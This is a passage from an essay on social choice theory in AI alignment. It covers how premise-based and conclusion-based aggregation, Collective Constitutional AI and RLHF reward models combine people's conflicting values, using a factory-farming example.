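Over a long chain of reasoning, support for the conclusion can fall well below support for each premise, even if no contradiction appears. Suppose 95% of people accept each of ten premises, and everyone agrees that some policy is right exactly when all ten are true. Every premise passes the 90% threshold. But if people's views on the premises are unrelated, only about 60% accept all ten and therefore the policy. With other patterns of belief, the share could be as low as half. The AI would accept every reason for the policy but not the policy itself.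 If it inferred the policy anyway, it could act against the wishes of nearly half of humanity, even though it relied only on widely accepted premises.

This suggests the plan would work best for a short list of broad judgments. For example, people with very different values might all want to avoid a war that kills everyone, and the AI would not need a long argument to connect that wish to action. The plan would work much less well for a detailed code of law, in which each rule depends on many others.

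### When silence decides

The farms stay open whenever the AI takes no position, so the rule favours whatever happens by default, and people who want change need far more support than people who don't.

Suppose the AI treats a lack of agreement on the ban as a decision against it, so that C needs more than 90% support and not-C needs only 10%. If 91% of people accept P and 91% accept Q, as many as 18% could reject one or the other and so oppose the ban. The AI would then accept both premises and reject the conclusion. To rule this out, Dietrich and List's condition on thresholds requires more than 95% support for each premise. Fewer than 10% of people could then reject at least one premise, so more than 90% would have to support the ban. If the AI left the ban undecided instead, a lower threshold of more than two-thirds support for every proposition would be enough.

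The outcome also depends on the wording of the question. Majority voting gives the same result whether people vote on banning factory farming or on allowing it, but a 90% rule may not. If 60% of people want a ban, a vote on banning fails and the farms stay open. If the AI instead asks whether it should let the farms operate, only 40% say yes, with the same opinions, and the farms close. Yudkowsky's distinction between preventing a specific outcome and steering towards one does not settle which question to ask, because a ban prevents a practice and also steers the world towards a particular way of producing food.

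A defender of the plan can reply that people would choose a cautious default for themselves. An AI that acted for everyone could make irreversible mistakes, while inaction leaves people free to keep arguing and pass their own laws. Someone who can't tell which disputes she will lose may prefer an AI that stays out of most of them to one that enforces the majority's view every time. Smith's limited convergence partly supports this, since all his ideal agents want not to interfere with others, though they also want others to have help.

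This is a good reason for caution about new and irreversible steps. It is a weaker reason to let existing harm continue, and weaker still when those who suffer it have no say in the default. If humans agreed to leave factory farming alone until nearly everyone opposed it, the animals would suffer most from the wait.

Yudkowsky would also let the extrapolated people replace his rule, but they would have to approve the replacement under the existing rule. If that rule required 90% agreement and only 80% wanted a lower threshold, the 90% threshold would stay. The designers' initial choice could therefore last even if most of humanity, fully informed, would reject it.

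## Does the problem arise in present methods for giving AI the public's values?

The problem can arise in present methods, but a literature search found no study that directly tests whether it does. Developers usually collect the public's values in one of two ways. They ask people to vote on general principles for a model to follow, or they ask people to compare particular answers, then train the model to give the kind people prefer.

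Voting on principles resembles voting on premises, and comparing answers resembles voting on conclusions. This is an interpretation, but Caputo (2026) draws a related parallel with legal theory in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*. He compares training on principles to Dworkin's account of law, which centres on principle, and training on cases to Sunstein's account, in which judges reason by analogy.

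Suppose a farm manager asks a chatbot how to fit more hens into a shed. The three people in the farming example agree that the chatbot should refuse if and only if both animal suffering counts morally and chatbots should not help anyone profit from suffering that counts. Person 1 accepts both principles, person 2 only the first and person 3 only the second. A chatbot that followed the majority's principles would refuse, but one trained on the majority's choice between a refusal and a helpful answer would help.

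### Voting on principles

In 2023 the AI developer Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input into AI, asked about 1,000 Americans to choose rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes the exercise. The organisers wanted a sample that represented US adults by age, gender, income and region. But they kept only people who had recently read about and discussed generative AI, because others had submitted confused statements in pilots. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people submit statements and vote on one another's. Starting from 21 examples, they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

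Moderators cut the statements to 275 by removing those that were hateful, irrelevant, duplicated or technically infeasible. Polis had found two groups of participants with different opinions, and Anthropic kept the statements that passed a threshold of consensus in both. It dropped a statement that AI should put the common good above individual rights and one that AI should put individual liberty above collective welfare. It then merged similar statements and reworded them to make a constitution of 75 principles.

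This way of handling conflict resembles the high thresholds in earlier sections and has the same limits. Both groups are unlikely to support two principles that directly contradict each other. But each participant voted on fewer than 40 statements on average, so the votes do not show how many people would accept the whole list. If each of the 75 principles had 95% support, and people's views on each were unrelated to their views on the others, only about 2% of people would accept all 75.

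The principles also leave out most of the doctrine. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) includes one principle that favours the answer most helpful to the user and another that favours the answer least likely to harm "the user or anyone else". A person can accept both without contradiction, because neither determines which takes priority when they conflict. The principles also don't settle whether a hen counts as "anyone else", so two people could vote for the harm principle and want opposite answers for the farm manager.

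Something else has to set the balance between the public's values. In Constitutional AI, the training method that Anthropic used, a grader model picks which of two possible answers better fits a principle. Its choices train a preference model, which scores answers during the chatbot's training. Anthropic's first attempts produced models that would answer "hey" with an apology for their harmful previous responses. Too much of the training data concerned harmlessness, so the team gave that data less weight, relying on human evaluations of the results. That was a sensible repair, but it means the developers set the balance between two publicly chosen values by looking at particular answers, the same kind of adjustment that Pettit's judges made in the retrial case.

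Repetition caused another difficulty. Anthropic merged duplicates, partly so that an idea would not gain weight just because several people proposed it. It was unsure that this was the right choice and acknowledged that keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion better. The final list still contains several principles about giving truthful or accurate answers. Repeated propositions can also distort the median rule by giving one idea extra weight.

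Using the public constitution had modest measured effects. Anthropic trained one small model on it and another on the company's own 58 principles. The two models did equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, most clearly for disability and physical appearance. Both models' answers to opinion surveys were closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives.

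None of these tests measured whether the model reached the verdicts participants would have, or even whether it obeyed each principle. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows specific principles in its constitution.

### Learning from people's choices

The most common way to train on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model, which assigns each answer a numerical score, then learns to predict their choices. Under the usual formula, if answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the probability that a person prefers A is

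1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73% and a gap of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as likely as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers without moving too far from how it answered before.

When people disagree, fitting the reward model this way also acts as a voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the data are complete and every answer has a separate score, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative.

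*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. When each person compares each pair of colours, red wins seven comparisons, blue six and green two. A reward model trained on these comparisons therefore favours red, although three of the five people like blue best.

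Without green, blue would beat red by three to two. Everyone ranks green just below red, so green acts as a slightly worse copy of red that gives red five wins. RLHF therefore violates independence, because the group's ranking of red and blue depends on what people think of green. Halpern and colleagues think this sensitivity to near-copies is especially natural for language models, which can express the same answer in many slightly different ways.

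The majority's ranking of the colours is consistent, but the fitted scores do not match it. In other cases, no scores could match the majority's preferences. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that this happens exactly when those preferences contain a cycle. Suppose a user asks what the government should do about factory farming, and the possible answers recommend the meat tax, the cage ban and the full ban, which formed a majority cycle earlier. Each answer would have to score higher than the next all the way round the cycle, and therefore higher than itself, which is impossible. If there is no cycle and no tie, the majority's preferences form a single ranking, and any scores that follow that ranking will match them.

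In this cycle, every answer wins half of its comparisons, so all three get the same score. Training on that score doesn't change how often the chatbot gives each of the three answers relative to the others, so the policy it recommends most often would depend on what it had learned from its earlier training text.

Liu and colleagues also show that cycles arise under mild conditions when each person ranks the answers without ties and the rankings follow a standard probability model. But a cycle among three bad answers does no harm if a majority prefers some other answer to each of them. The theorem is also about a model of how people might rank answers, and does not measure how often real preferences form cycles.

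### Contradictions between conversations

A reward model avoids cycles by giving each answer one number, but it ranks only answers to the same prompt, so the discursive dilemma can still arise between prompts. Suppose users ask about P, Q and C from the farming table in three separate conversations. If each question has only two possible answers, yes and no, the Borda ranking is the same as the majority's. A chatbot trained on the three people's choices would then learn to answer yes to P and Q but no to C.

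Each answer would have the higher score for its own prompt, but together the three answers would contradict the doctrine that everyone accepts. Fitting the scores does not require the higher-scoring answers to be consistent. If a developer also trained the chatbot to be consistent across conversations, the chatbot would have to give up at least one of the majority's answers, and people's comparisons would not determine which.

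In practice, a reward model uses one set of parameters to score all answers, which lets it score answers that nobody has compared. The shared parameters make the scores depend on one another, but not logically. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a simple model of this kind can score one answer above another even when everyone prefers the other, because the parameters that best fit all the comparisons together can get a unanimous one wrong. Fitting people's choices on many cases at once can therefore overrule everyone, much as premise voting can.

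### What a bare choice leaves out

A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much this can reduce average welfare. They represent the value each person places on an answer as a number between 0 and 1, and assume that people choose at random according to the formula above, with the gap in value multiplied by a number β. The higher β is, the more reliably people choose the answer they value more. A method's distortion is the best attainable average welfare divided by the average welfare the method achieves, in the worst case that fits the comparisons.

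Suppose β is 10 and 30% of people value a careful answer at 1 and a breezy one at 0. The rest value the breezy answer at 0.1 and the careful one at 0. The careful answer has an average value of 0.3 and the breezy one 0.07. The first group almost always chooses the careful answer, and the second chooses the breezy one 73% of the time. The breezy answer therefore wins about 51% of all comparisons, and a method that picks the winner gets less than a quarter of the attainable welfare. The comparisons cannot reveal the mistake, because the same 51% would result if everyone very slightly preferred the breezy answer.

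According to Gölz and colleagues, no method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below about β/2 when β is large. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. Instead of using scores, it looks for a way of answering that does at least as well as any other in direct comparisons. RLHF does worse. If there is no limit on how far training may move the chatbot, RLHF's distortion is at least about β and at most of the order of β². With such a limit, which is normal in practice, RLHF's distortion can be exponentially worse than Nash learning's, and it has no upper bound if the developer does not draw the pairs of answers independently from one fixed distribution.

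These are worst cases, so they don't show how much welfare people lose with today's chatbots, but they show that the choice of training method affects whose preferences count for more.

When preferences form a cycle, Nash learning picks an answer at random. In the farming cycle, it would recommend each of the three policies a third of the time. This treats the three people equally and may be tolerable for a chatbot that gives advice, but it is a poor way to choose a law. It also does nothing to keep the answers to different questions consistent.

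### Is a democratic method impossible?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, uses impossibility results from voting theory to argue that no single voting procedure can align an AI with everyone through RLHF. He adds that any attempt will violate some individual's private ethical preferences. He concludes that governments should require developers to disclose their voting rules, and that developers should align models with particular groups of users instead of with everyone.

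The case for disclosure is strong, but "impossible" is too strong a word. Arrow's theorem rules out only a voting rule that meets all of its conditions. RLHF violates the independence condition, as the colour example shows, and still produces a ranking. Using narrower groups doesn't solve the problem, because a smaller group can still contain all three positions in the farming table, as the original group of three does, and a ban applies to people in every group.

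Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, caution that elections and RLHF differ in ways that affect how the classic theorems apply. An election has a short list of candidates, and each voter can rank them all. A reward model learns from a few people's choices between a few answers and must generalize to prompts, answers and people it has no data on. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) adds that the real alternatives are whole models, each with a vast number of parameters, and proposes comparing the models by their impact.

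Later work also limits the criticism that RLHF ignores majorities. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects majority preferences if only one person judges each comparison. The problem with the colours therefore depends partly on how a developer collects feedback.

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) treat voting theory more as a source of methods than of obstacles. They want developers to use it when deciding who gives feedback, what kind to collect and how to combine it. They also consider a worry close to the discursive dilemma, that inconsistent feedback from different people might make a system behave inconsistently.

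Seth Baum is more sceptical. In *Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence* (2020), he argues that society's view is a weak foundation for an AI's ethics, because society has no single view until somebody answers the questions for designers that he lists, which came up at the start. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) agree in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. They argue that combining people's views still requires moral choices but moves them into the design of the procedure, where they are harder to see.

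Both sides can be right, because voting theory helps designers avoid rules with obvious defects and explain the rule they choose, but it doesn't determine which rule they should use. The apologetic chatbot is evidence for the sceptics' view, since Anthropic had to balance helpfulness against harmlessness after the public had finished voting.

### Asking the same people for reasons and verdicts

The evidence that comes closest to a test is in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people about how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out the behaviour it intends. Respondents largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some passages in response to the disagreements.

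In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), people from 19 countries each saw up to 20 prompts on subjects that involve values, such as universal basic income. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers. They then rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, and could add criteria of their own. They did not vote on the Model Spec's principles. The same people thus gave something like a conclusion, in their rankings, and something like premises, in their ratings of the criteria.

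The criteria often conflicted. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the chatbot should avoid religious commentary, and another was that it should include relevant Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues published the full set of about 15,000 criteria and a shorter version, for which language models and human reviewers chose up to four highly rated and compatible criteria per prompt. They acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

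They then scored answers by the criteria and compared the scores with people's rankings. In the original data, scores from the full set of criteria put two answers in the same order as the crowd did 61% of the time, and scores from the shorter set did so 58% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In a follow-up with new answers and some new participants, the figures were 75% and 76%, but the answers differed too much between the two studies for a direct comparison.

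In the original data, the crowd's criteria conflicted with its ranking for about four pairs in ten. This conflict is not evidence of a discursive dilemma. People may have left out criteria that mattered to them, and the scoring rule may have weighted the criteria badly. Individual participants may also have been inconsistent, whereas the dilemma arises among people who are each consistent.

The scoring method also hides the dilemma. Suppose each person rated every criterion and ranked answers by adding up their own ratings. Adding up the group's average ratings would then give each answer the same score as averaging everyone's totals for it, so the group's reasons could never conflict with its average verdict. A conflict could reappear if the researchers instead counted yes-or-no votes on each criterion, as Polis does with principles.

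Other studies find that people's views of principles depend on how researchers ask. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), factual accuracy was an important reason for people's choices between two whole constitutions, but it ranked only tenth when they rated the 20 principles one at a time. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues report a gap between stated principles and the choices people make when they compare answers. They also use those choices to estimate which principle tends to win when two conflict, in effect inferring the doctrine from the verdicts.

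*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests a simpler reason for such gaps: people readily endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered. It proposes giving people forced trade-offs to see whether their principles predict their judgments about particular cases. This would test whether each person is consistent, which a test of the dilemma would need to check first.

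Researchers could then select the people whose principles and verdicts are consistent and find the majority view on each principle. They could work out which answer those views imply and compare it with the answer most of the same people chose. They would also have to ask each person how they think the principles combine. OpenAI's data nearly allow this, but only about 17 people took part for each prompt, and nobody else rated the criteria that a participant wrote.
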